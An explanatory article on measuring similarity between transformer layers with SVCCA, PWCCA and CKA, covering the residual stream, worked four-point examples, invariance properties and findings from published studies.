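# Similarity between transformer layers measured with CKA and SVCCA

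## What it means to compare two layers of a transformer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. It turns each token of a text (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers, each of which changes it. To measure how much a stretch of layers changes the vectors, researchers compare the vectors at two depths. Two common measures are singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA). Each gives a pair of layers one number between 0 and 1, and the numbers for all pairs form a similarity matrix.

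The approach has roots in neuroscience. The recording channels of a brain scan don't match the units of a computer model one to one, so *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed comparing tables of how differently each system responds to every pair of stimuli. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) applied an older statistical method, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), to the layers of neural networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA to compare layers and returned to using tables of values for pairs of inputs.

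### The residual stream

Each layer of a transformer has two sublayers: attention, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately. Neither replaces the vector. Each computes an output of the same width and adds it on. If xₗ is a token's vector on entry to layer l, aₗ the attention output and mₗ the feed-forward output, then

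xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + aₗ + mₗ

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Because every step is an addition, the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's embedding (the vector it starts with) and all the sublayer outputs so far. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative. Subtracting the vector before a layer from the vector after it gives that layer's contribution, xₗ₊₁ − xₗ, which *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) uses to study the Llama and Qwen models.

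Some recent models do more than add each layer's output to its input. The model series in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps several parallel vectors for each token. If Sₗ is the stack of these vectors, the update is Sₗ₊₁ = BₗSₗ + CₗFₗ(AₗSₗ). Aₗ combines the vectors into one input, the layer Fₗ processes it, Cₗ distributes the output, and Bₗ mixes the existing vectors with each other. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) compares this design with ordinary addition and with Attention Residuals, in which learned weights set how much each earlier output counts. Before comparing layers in a model with parallel vectors, a researcher has to choose which vector, or which combination of vectors, represents each layer.

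Even under the plain rule, "the representation at layer l" is ambiguous. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, a documentation page for a library that records a model's internal activations, lists separate sampling points for the stream as it enters a layer, after attention, and as it leaves the layer. There is also a normalized version, because in the usual design each sublayer receives a copy of the stream rescaled token by token, while the stream itself is left unscaled. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* shows that the library also has a separate name for the vectors after the model's final normalization.

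Dividing each token's vector by its own length generally changes CKA and CCA scores. It keeps each vector's direction but shrinks long vectors more than short ones, which changes how the tokens lie relative to each other. A measure that depends only on the vectors' directions is unaffected.

### The activation matrix and four operations on it

To compare layers, researchers run the same inputs through the model and record the vectors at each layer. Each layer's vectors form an activation matrix X with n rows and d columns, where d is the length of each vector. A row can represent one token or one text. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) uses one row for each token position in all its texts. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) averages the token vectors within each text, which gives 1,000 rows for 1,000 short stories and 768 columns for the small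 language model GPT-2. Row i must represent the same token or text in both layers' matrices.

A made-up layer with two dimensions and four tokens is enough to show the operations that SVCCA and CKA build on.

| Token | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | After centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 10 | 2 | (−3, −1) |
| cats | 10 | 4 | (−3, 1) |
| bus | 16 | 2 | (3, −1) |
| buses | 16 | 4 | (3, 1) |

Centering subtracts each column's mean, here 13 and 3, leaving only the differences between rows. Before centering, all four vectors point in nearly the same direction because they share a large common part. Afterwards, "cat" and "buses" point in exactly opposite directions.

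The Gram matrix XXᵀ is the n by n table of dot products between all pairs of rows. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. In the centered example, "cat" has a dot product of 10 with itself, 8 with "cats", −8 with "bus" and −10 with "buses". The table shows which tokens the layer places close together and which far apart, but not their coordinates. Its size depends only on the number of rows, so layers of different widths give tables of the same size.

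Principal components are directions of variation in the data, ranked by how much of the variance each explains. In the example, the first principal component is the contrast between animals and vehicles, which explains 90% of the variance, and the second is the contrast between singular and plural, which explains the remaining 10%. In a real layer, a component is usually a weighted combination of many columns rather than a single column.

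A rotation turns the whole space while preserving all lengths and angles. The term here covers any orthogonal transformation, including reflections. A quarter turn takes "cat" from (−3, −1) to (1, −3) and "cats" from (−3, 1) to (−1, −3), and their dot product is still 8. Whether two layers that differ by a rotation should count as the same depends on the case. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, give the example of word vectors whose axes have a fixed meaning, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright". Rotating those vectors would make them hard to interpret because the axes would lose their meanings.

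### What "change" can mean

A representation can change between two layers in three ways. Each token's vector may point in a different direction, the tokens may be arranged differently relative to one another, or a linear reader, meaning a weighted sum of the coordinates, may no longer be able to extract the same facts. The amount of change can differ widely among the three, and each of the common measures responds to a different one.

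Cosine similarity measures how closely a token's vectors at the two layers align in direction. It is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The value is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Researchers usually average it over tokens. Doubling a vector's length does not change the score.

CKA compares how two layers arrange a set of samples by measuring the overlap of the layers' centered Gram matrices. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, reports both cosine similarity, to compare the direction of each sample's representation, and CKA, to compare the structure of the whole set.

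CCA comes closest to answering the question about the linear reader. It finds the weighted sums of one layer's columns that correlate most strongly with weighted sums of the other's. SVCCA does the same after dropping each layer's lowest-variance principal components.

Three changes to the made-up layer affect these measures differently. The cosine column uses the vectors before centering, and the CCA column gives the average of the two correlations.

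| Change from one layer to the next | Mean cosine | CKA | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turn of the whole space | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dimension 2 stretched threefold | 0.93 | 0.78 | 1 |
| "bus" and "buses" trade values in dimension 2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

The quarter turn leaves every vector at right angles to its original direction, but the distances between tokens stay the same, and a linear readout can still recover all the information if its weights are turned the same way. Tripling one coordinate barely changes the vectors' directions, but it puts "cat" as far from "cats" as from "bus", and CKA falls. A linear readout still loses no information, because it can divide its weight on that coordinate by three.

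The last row shows that two layers can score close to 1 even when they differ in what can be read from them linearly. Swapping the values barely lowers the cosine and CKA scores, because it affects only the direction that carries 10% of the variance. But after the swap, no weighted sum of the two columns can separate singular from plural, although a nonlinear classifier that uses both columns could still separate them.

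Researchers disagree about whether a similarity measure should ignore stretching, as CCA does. Raghu and colleagues wanted this property because it allows comparison between layers and networks that have no natural alignment. Kornblith and colleagues object that the scale of a direction is meaningful. They argue that networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large principal components, but a measure that ignores scale gives a match in large components no more weight than a match in small ones.

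### Two layers of one model, or two models

Much of the literature on these measures grew out of comparing separately trained networks, whose coordinates need not correspond. A transformer's residual stream has no built-in axes. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that one can rotate it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) rotated a trained model whose normalization step does not depend on the axes. Its loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, rose by less than the usual difference between two training runs. Two models can therefore compute the same function while the cosine between their vectors is close to zero. If their widths differ, the cosine is undefined. Comparing pairs of examples within each model avoids both problems. In *Getting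 Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) describe representational similarity analysis as a bridge from incompatible spaces to compatible ones.

The layers of one transformer share a width and a coordinate system, because each layer's output is added to the residual stream coordinate by coordinate. A token's vector at layer 10 can therefore be compared directly with its vector at layer 11. A rotation between the two comes from the model's computation, whereas a rotation between separately trained models may only reflect an arbitrary difference in their axes.

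This holds only for the residual stream. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* samples 11 sites of differing widths inside each layer, including the attention queries and the middle of the feed-forward network, and compares them using CKA.

Direct comparison also has a weakness, because a few dimensions can dominate it. The architecture gives no axis a special role, but trained models develop special axes. In a model with 200 million parameters, Elhage and colleagues found that a typical layer had extreme values in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 dimensions. These dimensions weigh heavily in a dot product, so if they persist from one layer to the next, they keep the cosine similarity high regardless of the other dimensions.

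### Reading a similarity matrix

Researchers usually draw the similarity matrix as a heatmap, with layers along both axes and a color for each score. The matrix below is an invented example with six layers.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| **2** | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| **3** | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
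| **4** | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| **5** | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| **6** | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Each diagonal entry compares a layer with itself and is always 1, so it carries no information. The two halves of the matrix mirror each other. Entries next to the diagonal compare neighbouring layers, and those in the corners farthest from it compare the earliest layers with the latest.

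A block is a run of consecutive layers that all score high with each other and lower with layers outside the run. It appears as a bright square on the diagonal of the matrix. The matrix above has two blocks, layers 1 to 3 and layers 4 to 6. (Many papers also use "block" for a single transformer layer.) *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) locates the boundaries between blocks by subtracting each row of the matrix from the next and taking the length of the difference. In the example, that length is 0.98 between layers 3 and 4 and 0.12 between every other pair of adjacent layers.

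Many matrices have no such boundary. *What Do Lorentz-Equivariant Jet Taggers Learn?* (2026) computes CKA for three 12-layer transformers that classify particle jets, using 5,000 jets and three training runs per model. Similarity is high between adjacent layers and declines gradually with distance, but remains substantial between early and late layers. The study concludes that the representation evolves with depth and does not reorganize at any one layer, and it warns that the matrices do not show which physical quantities the layers encode. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also reports similar neighbouring layers and less similar distant ones for LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in masked tokens over several passes. The pattern appears with both cosine similarity and CKA, so neighbouring layers in that model are alike in both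 the direction of their vectors and the arrangement of the tokens.

A heatmap is easy to misread without checking its color scale. The jet study uses a scale from 0 to 1, but on a scale that starts at 0.9, differences of a few hundredths can look like sharp blocks. The orientation also varies. The jet study puts the first layer at the bottom left, while other heatmaps start at the top left, as the table above does.

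Stripes and checkerboards in a similarity matrix often reflect where in the network the activations were sampled. Kornblith and colleagues found a grid pattern in a 62-layer ResNet, an image network that, like a transformer, adds each unit's output to a running sum. Activations taken after the addition resembled one another, but activations from inside the units did not. A matrix that alternates between the two kinds of sampling point therefore shows a grid that reflects the architecture and is little evidence of any change with depth. When they plotted the two kinds separately, they found that layers working at the same image resolution were more similar to each other than to layers at other resolutions.

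## How SVCCA scores two layers

For two activation matrices X and Y with the same n rows, the SVCCA procedure of Raghu and colleagues has five steps:

1. Center both matrices.
2. Decompose each one as X = USVᵀ. The columns of V are the principal components. S holds one singular value per component, and its square is proportional to the variance that the component explains. The columns of U hold the rows' coordinates on each component, rescaled so that every column has length 1.
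3. Keep the top components that together explain 99% of the variance: p of them for X and q for Y.
4. Find the canonical correlations. The first, ρ₁, is the highest correlation that a weighted sum of X's kept components can reach with a weighted sum of Y's. The second is the highest that remains when each new sum must be uncorrelated with the earlier sum from its own layer. This continues up to r = min(p, q).
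5. Average them: SVCCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁ + … + ρᵣ) / r.

Step 4 can be computed directly. If P holds the kept columns of U for X, and Q those for Y, the canonical correlations are the singular values of PᵀQ. All the columns of P and Q have length 1, however much variance their components explained, so this step discards information about scale. Some researchers average the squared correlations rather than the correlations themselves, which gives weak ones less influence. Klabunde and colleagues list both versions as standard.

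### A stretch that leaves the score at 1

Four points in two dimensions are enough to check the calculation by hand. The second layer is a copy of the first with the second coordinate multiplied by 4.

| Token | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | (2, 4) |
| b | (2, −1) | (2, −4) |
| c | (−2, 1) | (−2, 4) |
| d | (−2, −1) | (−2, −4) |

Both layers are already centered. In the first layer, coordinate 1 explains 80% of the variance and coordinate 2 explains 20%. The stretch reverses these shares. Step 3 keeps both components in each layer.

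In both layers, rescaling to length 1 turns the first coordinate into (½, ½, −½, −½) and the second into (½, −½, ½, −½). Only their order differs between the layers, because the stretch made the second coordinate the larger component. PᵀQ then has 0s on the diagonal and 1s off it. Its singular values are both 1, so both canonical correlations and the SVCCA score are 1.

But the arrangement of the tokens has changed. In the first layer, a's nearest neighbour is b, at a distance of 2, while c is 4 away. In the second layer, c is still 4 away but b is 8 away.

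### Why this invariance seemed useful, and what it costs

Kornblith and colleagues describe an argument for ignoring such a stretch. Suppose the next layer multiplies X by a weight matrix W. If an invertible matrix A changes X into XA, then replacing W with A⁻¹W gives the same product, because XA·A⁻¹W = XW. The network's output doesn't change, so arguably the similarity score shouldn't either.

In a transformer this argument holds only approximately, because normalization usually rescales each token's vector before the next weights act on it. A stretch generally lengthens some tokens' vectors more than others, and no single weight matrix can undo the resulting differences after normalization.

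The invariance becomes a problem when a layer is wide and the sample is small. Kornblith and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers any measure s whose score stays the same when an invertible matrix multiplies its first input. If X and Y are both n by d matrices of rank n, meaning that their n rows are linearly independent, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z, so s cannot be used to distinguish X from Y.

The proof constructs an invertible matrix A that turns one layer, X, into the other, Y. X has at least as many columns as rows, so one can add rows to it until it is square and invertible, and do the same with Y. Multiplying the inverse of the enlarged X by the enlarged Y gives A, and XA = Y. By assumption the score is the same for X and XA, so it is the same for X and Y.

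Stretching, skewing and shifting can turn any triangle into any other, so two layers with three tokens and two dimensions always have a CCA score of 1, unless the points of one layer lie on a line. Centering the data removes the shift and lowers the highest possible rank for n tokens to n − 1, so full-rank layers always score 1 once their width reaches n − 1, rather than n. With 700 tokens, any two layers of the 768-dimensional GPT-2 whose centered matrices have the highest possible rank would get a CCA score of 1, whatever the layers compute. With moderately more tokens than dimensions, a score of 1 is no longer guaranteed, but scores are still high by chance.

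Kornblith and colleagues also object that training depends on scale. Even in a linear model, gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the input varies most, so a stretch that a later layer could undo still affects what the network learns.

The four-point example has a real counterpart in transformers that translate English into German. Encoder activations for 75,804 tokens were recorded before and after a step that multiplies each column by its own learned factor. The CCA scores were identical at the two points, but CKA showed a checkerboard pattern after the scaling, and the pattern recurred across training runs.

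### What the 99% threshold does

The truncation in step 3 partly removes SVCCA's invariance to invertible linear maps. Kornblith and colleagues note that such a map does not change the SVCCA score only if the same subspace stays above the threshold.

An extreme version of the four-point data multiplies the second coordinate by 0.2 in one layer and by 20 in the other. In the first layer, the first coordinate then explains 99.01% of the variance, so step 3 drops the second. In the other layer, the second coordinate explains 99.01%, so step 3 drops the first. The two remaining coordinates are uncorrelated, so SVCCA is 0, although CCA without truncation is still 1.

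The result also depends on how one reads the 99% rule. Raghu and colleagues describe it as a share of variance, but the formula in their appendix adds up the singular values rather than their squares. By that formula, the larger coordinate accounts for only 91% of the total in each layer, so step 3 keeps both coordinates and SVCCA is 1. Papers that use SVCCA should state which rule they applied.

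In practice the effect can be much smaller. Raghu and colleagues compared image-network layers before and after batch normalization, which rescales each column, and the scores stayed almost perfect. They attribute the slight reduction to a change in which directions make up the 99%. In the translation transformers, the scaling step that left CCA unchanged raised SVCCA's accuracy at matching sublayers across training runs from 78.2% to 83.0%. A residual stream could be more sensitive. If a few dimensions with extreme values vary strongly between tokens, they can account for most of the variance and push everything else below the threshold.

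SVCCA truncates weak directions before applying CCA because CCA would give a faint, noisy direction the same weight as a strong one. Raghu and colleagues tested how many directions an image classifier needs by projecting a 512-unit layer onto its top SVCCA directions. With 25 directions and no retraining, the network was nearly as accurate as with all 512.

### Weighting the correlations instead

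Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, proposed a weighted average of the canonical correlations as a further remedy for noise. They compared layers during training with their final state and found that many canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had settled. They took the directions behind these correlations to be mostly noise, which would make a plain average too low.

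Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives each correlation a weight according to how much of the original layer its direction accounts for:

PWCCA(X, Y) = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here xⱼ is column j of X, and hᵢ is the weighted sum of X's columns that produced the correlation ρᵢ, scaled to length 1. In a test with artificial data, Morcos and colleagues combined dimensions shared by two networks with dimensions of unrelated noise. As the proportion of noise rose, the plain average increasingly underestimated the shared part, while PWCCA stayed largely stable. SVCCA did better than the plain average but worse than PWCCA.

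PWCCA takes its weights from only one of the two layers, so the order of the layers can change the score. If c and d swap second-coordinate values in the stretched four-point layer, the two layers' first coordinates still correlate perfectly, but their second coordinates no longer correlate at all. The plain average of the two correlations is 0.5. PWCCA is 0.67 with weights from the original layer, where the first coordinate is larger, and 0.33 with weights from the stretched layer.

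PWCCA's weighting doesn't make the score sensitive to the stretching of a layer. If SVD keeps matching directions before and after the stretch, every correlation is 1, so their weighted average is also 1. The absolute values in the formula also make the weights depend on the choice of axes, so PWCCA, unlike plain CCA, can change slightly under a rotation.

Researchers don't agree on which variant to prefer. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) uses PWCCA because it requires no additional settings, such as a threshold.

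### Reading the score as a count of shared dimensions

If every canonical correlation is close to 0 or 1, an SVCCA score of 0.6 means that the layers share about 60% of the smaller layer's kept dimensions. Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018), in *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, found correlations close to 0 or 1 in small networks with four hidden layers. They added up the correlations instead of averaging them, which gave a rough count of shared dimensions. Comparing a layer with itself gave an estimate of how many dimensions it used. In networks with 20 units per layer, the sums for the third and fourth layers across different random starting points were about 3 dimensions below that estimate.

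The average correlation approximates the fraction of matching dimensions only when each correlation is close to 0 or 1. Ten correlations of 0.6 have the same average as six of 1 and four of 0, but in the first case no dimension matches closely. The full list of correlations distinguishes the two cases.

The average also doesn't reflect differences in size. Raghu and colleagues describe a layer with 50 dimensions and two layers with 200 that both contain those 50. The remaining 150 dimensions are noise in one larger layer and carry useful information in the other. Truncation can remove the noise if its variance is low, leaving 50 components in the first and 200 in the second. But the average divides by the smaller number of components, which is 50 in both comparisons with the smaller layer, so both score 1. A score of 1 can therefore mean that one layer's kept dimensions are only a part of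 the other's, so p and q are worth reporting alongside it.

A recent variant gives more weight to high correlations. In *Looking Inside LLMs*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compare attention heads, the parallel units within an attention sublayer, by summing atanh(ρ) over the correlations ρ. This function turns 0.5 into 0.55, 0.9 into 1.47 and 0.99 into 2.65. The sum isn't capped at 1, so it isn't comparable with an ordinary SVCCA score.

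### What SVCCA and its variants have shown across transformer depth

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) used projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) to measure how much token representations change between consecutive layers. They trained transformers with six layers and 512 dimensions on translation, next-word prediction and masked-word prediction, keeping the architecture, training data and initial weights the same. They calculated the change as 1 minus the PWCCA score, using more than 100,000 tokens from 5,000 sentences.

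In the translation encoder, which reads the source sentence, the change shrank steadily from the bottom layer to the top, but it did not shrink steadily in the other two models. Voita and colleagues attribute this difference to the task, because a model that predicts words has to discard information about its input and build up information about its output, whereas the encoder only prepares material for the decoder. Frequent words changed more than rare ones at every layer of both the translation model and the next-word model, although the difference faded towards the top of the next-word model.

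Comparing every layer with a fixed reference shows whether successive changes add up or reverse each other, which scores between neighbouring layers don't show. *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (2021) made this comparison for wav2vec 2.0, a speech transformer that learns by identifying masked stretches of audio. CCA similarity to the model's input features fell with depth and then rose again, except in the last two layers. Voita and colleagues saw a similar return in their masked-word model, where a separate estimate of information about the input word declined and then recovered in the top two layers.

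Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, applied SVCCA with a 99% threshold to a translation transformer with 375 million parameters and 103 languages. They compared languages at the same layer, using nearly 3,000 sentences with the same meaning in every language. They averaged the token vectors within each sentence because words in different languages don't line up one to one. For translation into English, the representations of the source languages became more similar towards the top of the encoder. For translation out of English, the representations of the same English sentences diverged depending on the target language.

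Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, compared the layers of language models including BERT and GPT-2, both unit by unit and with SVCCA. For each layer, they averaged its unit-by-unit similarity to all other layers and subtracted its average SVCCA score. The difference mostly grew with depth, which they interpreted as a sign that higher layers concentrate information in individual units.

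Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-II*, tracked SVCCA scores while training a small 12-layer vision transformer for 100 epochs on ImageNet-100, a set of labelled photographs. They recorded one summary vector per image for 1,000 validation images. The mean SVCCA score over layers dropped sharply early in training and then levelled off. At the end of training, neighbouring layers were still highly correlated, apart from a dip between layers 4 and 5.

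CKA was also lowest between layers 4 and 5, so SVCCA's threshold is unlikely to have caused the dip. But the result comes from one model, and 1,000 images is a small sample for vectors of 384 numbers, the standard width of this model. Kapil and Upla suggest the dip marks a transition from low-level to more abstract processing, but they call this speculative because they did not measure what the layers encode.

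*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that CKA has largely replaced SVCCA for comparing independently trained networks because CKA identifies corresponding layers more reliably. The study took models that had been through a data-forgetting procedure and compared them layer by layer with a retrained reference model. Similarity changed with depth in much the same way under both measures, but SVCCA showed smaller differences in the earlier layers and made the models look closer to the reference than CKA did.

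## How CKA scores two layers

CKA first measures how similar each token is to every other token within each layer, and then how closely the two layers' sets of similarities match. SVCCA instead pairs up directions in the two layers.

For centered activation matrices X and Y, the Gram matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ hold these relations, and the score is

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two tables' matching entries. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA is therefore the cosine similarity of the two tables, each read as one long list of numbers. It ranges from 0, when no column of X correlates with any column of Y, to 1, when one table is a positive multiple of the other.

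The four-point data from the previous section, in which the second layer multiplies the second coordinate by 4, give these dot products for token a:

| Dot product of a with | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 5 | 3 | −3 | −5 |
| Second layer | 20 | −12 | 12 | −20 |

In the first layer, a lies on the same side as b, and in the second, on the same side as c. The products of the entries in a's two rows add up to 100 − 36 − 36 + 100 = 128. The rows for the other three tokens have the same numbers in a different order, so the numerator is 4 × 128 = 512. The product of the norms is √272 × √4352 = 1088. CKA is therefore 512/1088, or about 0.47, whereas CCA gives 1.

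### The same score from the columns

Most code computes linear CKA without building a Gram matrix:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The two forms agree because of a property of the trace, the sum of a square matrix's diagonal entries. Moving the last factor of a product to the front doesn't change the trace, so

⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = ‖YᵀX‖²

The last step holds because YᵀXXᵀY is YᵀX multiplied by its own transpose, so its trace is the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX. Replacing Y with X shows that ‖XXᵀ‖ equals ‖XᵀX‖, which is the identity needed for the denominator.

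In the example, YᵀX has 16 in both diagonal positions and 0 elsewhere, so the numerator is again 16² + 16² = 512. Each entry of YᵀX is proportional to the covariance between a column of one layer and a column of the other. Comparing pairs of tokens is therefore equivalent, up to a constant factor, to adding up the squared covariances between all such pairs of columns.

The column form also saves memory. With 75,804 tokens, a Gram matrix has about 5.7 billion entries, while YᵀX for two 768-dimensional layers has 589,824.

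### HSIC and the RBF kernel

The numerator of CKA comes from an older statistic, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. It starts from a kernel, a function that gives a similarity value for any two rows. If K and L are the tables of kernel values for the two layers,

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

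Here H = I − 11ᵀ/n is the matrix that centers a table. With the dot product as kernel, HSIC is the sum of squared covariances described above. It grows when either layer's vectors get longer, so CKA divides it by √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)). With this kernel, CKA equals the RV coefficient, which statisticians have used since 1976.

The main alternative to the dot product is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σ²). The kernel equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls. Kornblith and colleagues choose σ as a fraction of the median distance between examples, so that doubling every vector in a layer leaves the score unchanged.

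The bandwidth can matter a great deal. The four-point data give the following scores:

| Kernel | CKA |
|---|---|
| RBF, σ = 0.2 × median distance | 1.00 |
| RBF, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 0.73 |
| RBF, σ = 0.8 × median distance | 0.49 |
| Linear | 0.47 |

At the narrowest bandwidth, each token is similar almost only to itself in both layers, so the two similarity tables are nearly identical however the tokens are arranged. As the bandwidth widens, the RBF score approaches the linear one. *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (2026) puts the remaining gap at the order of 1/σ². Its rule of thumb is that the two scores start to coincide when the bandwidth, in units of the median distance, is about the largest distance divided by the median.

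According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), nearly everyone uses the linear kernel, but the name "CKA" doesn't identify a single calculation. In *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) compared code from five research projects and needed 12 names to tell the versions apart. The versions differ in the kernel, in how they estimate HSIC and in whether they convert the result into an angle. Their scores on a single pair of datasets varied widely.

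### Overlaps weighted by variance

Splitting each layer into principal components shows how CKA relates to CCA. Let uᵢ be the rows' coordinates on component i of X, rescaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be the squared singular value, which is proportional to the variance that the component explains. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for Y. Then XXᵀ is the sum of the terms λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ, YYᵀ is the sum of the terms μⱼvⱼvⱼᵀ, and

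CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² √Σⱼμⱼ²)

Each term is the squared overlap between one component of X and one component of Y, multiplied by the variances of both components. If every λ and μ were 1 and the layers had the same number of components, the formula would give the average squared canonical correlation, so the two measures differ only in how they weight the components.

In the four-point data, CCA gives 1 because every component has a perfect partner. But the larger component of the first layer is paired with the smaller component of the second. The first coordinate has λ = 16 in both layers, while the second has λ = 4 in the first layer and 64 in the second. The numerator of CKA is 16 × 16 + 4 × 64 = 512. If the two larger components had matched each other, and the two smaller ones likewise, it would have been 16 × 64 + 4 × 16 = 1088, and CKA would have been 1.

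Kornblith and colleagues describe a family of measures that connects CCA with CKA. These measures replace each λ with λ/(λ + κ) and each μ with μ/(μ + κ). At κ = 0 every component has a weight of 1, as in CCA. As κ grows, the weights become proportional to variance and the score approaches CKA. For the four-point data, the score falls from 1 at κ = 0 to 0.81 at κ = 16 and 0.47 in the limit. They don't recommend the intermediate versions for exploratory work, because a researcher would have to choose κ.

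CKA gives large components more weight than their share of the variance, because it multiplies the variances from both layers. In a two-component layer, a component with 80% of the variance accounts for 94% of the layer's squared norm, and one very large component can almost determine the score by itself. In the first section's example, the singular–plural direction had 10% of the variance but accounted for only about 1% of the squared norm, so CKA stayed at 0.99 after the swap.

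Kornblith and colleagues prefer this weighting because separately trained networks mainly share their large components. In the layer before the output, two of their image classifiers shared about ten components, and there were ten image classes.

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested how sensitive CKA and PWCCA are to the loss of principal components. They deleted components from the last layer of BERT, a masked-word language model, starting with the smallest, and measured how accurately a linear classifier could still judge the sentiment of film reviews. They counted the damage as detectable once the distance from the intact layer exceeded the usual distance between two training runs. The CKA distance passed this threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance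 is 50%). The PWCCA distance passed it after they had deleted about 55%, when accuracy was still 75%.

The threshold in this test depends on differences between training runs, which don't arise when both layers belong to one model. CKA gives little weight to small components in either case, so a score near 1 between two layers of a residual stream is weak evidence that low-variance information has survived.

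### Which linear maps leave CKA unchanged

Rotating a layer's activations X, or multiplying them all by a constant, doesn't change CKA. A rotation Q turns the Gram matrix XXᵀ into XQQᵀXᵀ, which equals XXᵀ. Multiplying X by a constant c multiplies every entry of the Gram matrix by c², and the denominator of CKA cancels that factor.

Applying an invertible matrix A to a layer's activations X generally changes the CKA score, because the Gram matrix XXᵀ becomes XAAᵀXᵀ. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AAᵀ between X and Xᵀ changes the relative size of the components unless it is a multiple of the identity matrix.

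*Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) wrongly describes CKA as invariant to invertible linear transformations. It cites Kornblith and colleagues, whose table of invariances marks linear CKA as lacking this one. The four-point stretch is a counterexample, since it can be undone by dividing the second coordinate by 4, yet the CKA score is 0.47 rather than 1. CCA does have this invariance, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) and *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) correctly state.

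Peng and colleagues trained a language model with several parallel residual streams and used CKA to compare the streams within each layer. In the middle layers the streams fell into two groups, with high CKA inside each group and lower CKA between them. The paper mistakenly describes CKA as invariant to invertible linear maps. This doesn't affect the scores, but it changes what a low score means. If CKA had this invariance, a lower score would mean that no invertible linear map turns a stream in one group into a stream in the other. Because CKA lacks it, two streams could contain the same linearly readable information, scaled differently in different directions, and still score low.

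How low CKA falls depends on the size of the stretch. If two uncorrelated features have variances in the ratio M to 1 in one layer and 1 to M in the other, CKA is 2M/(M² + 1). The four-point data have M = 4, and at M = 100 the score is 0.02. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) derives the same expression for two representations that are related by an invertible linear map and produce identical outputs in the next layer. CKA can therefore be arbitrarily close to 0 for functionally equivalent layers.

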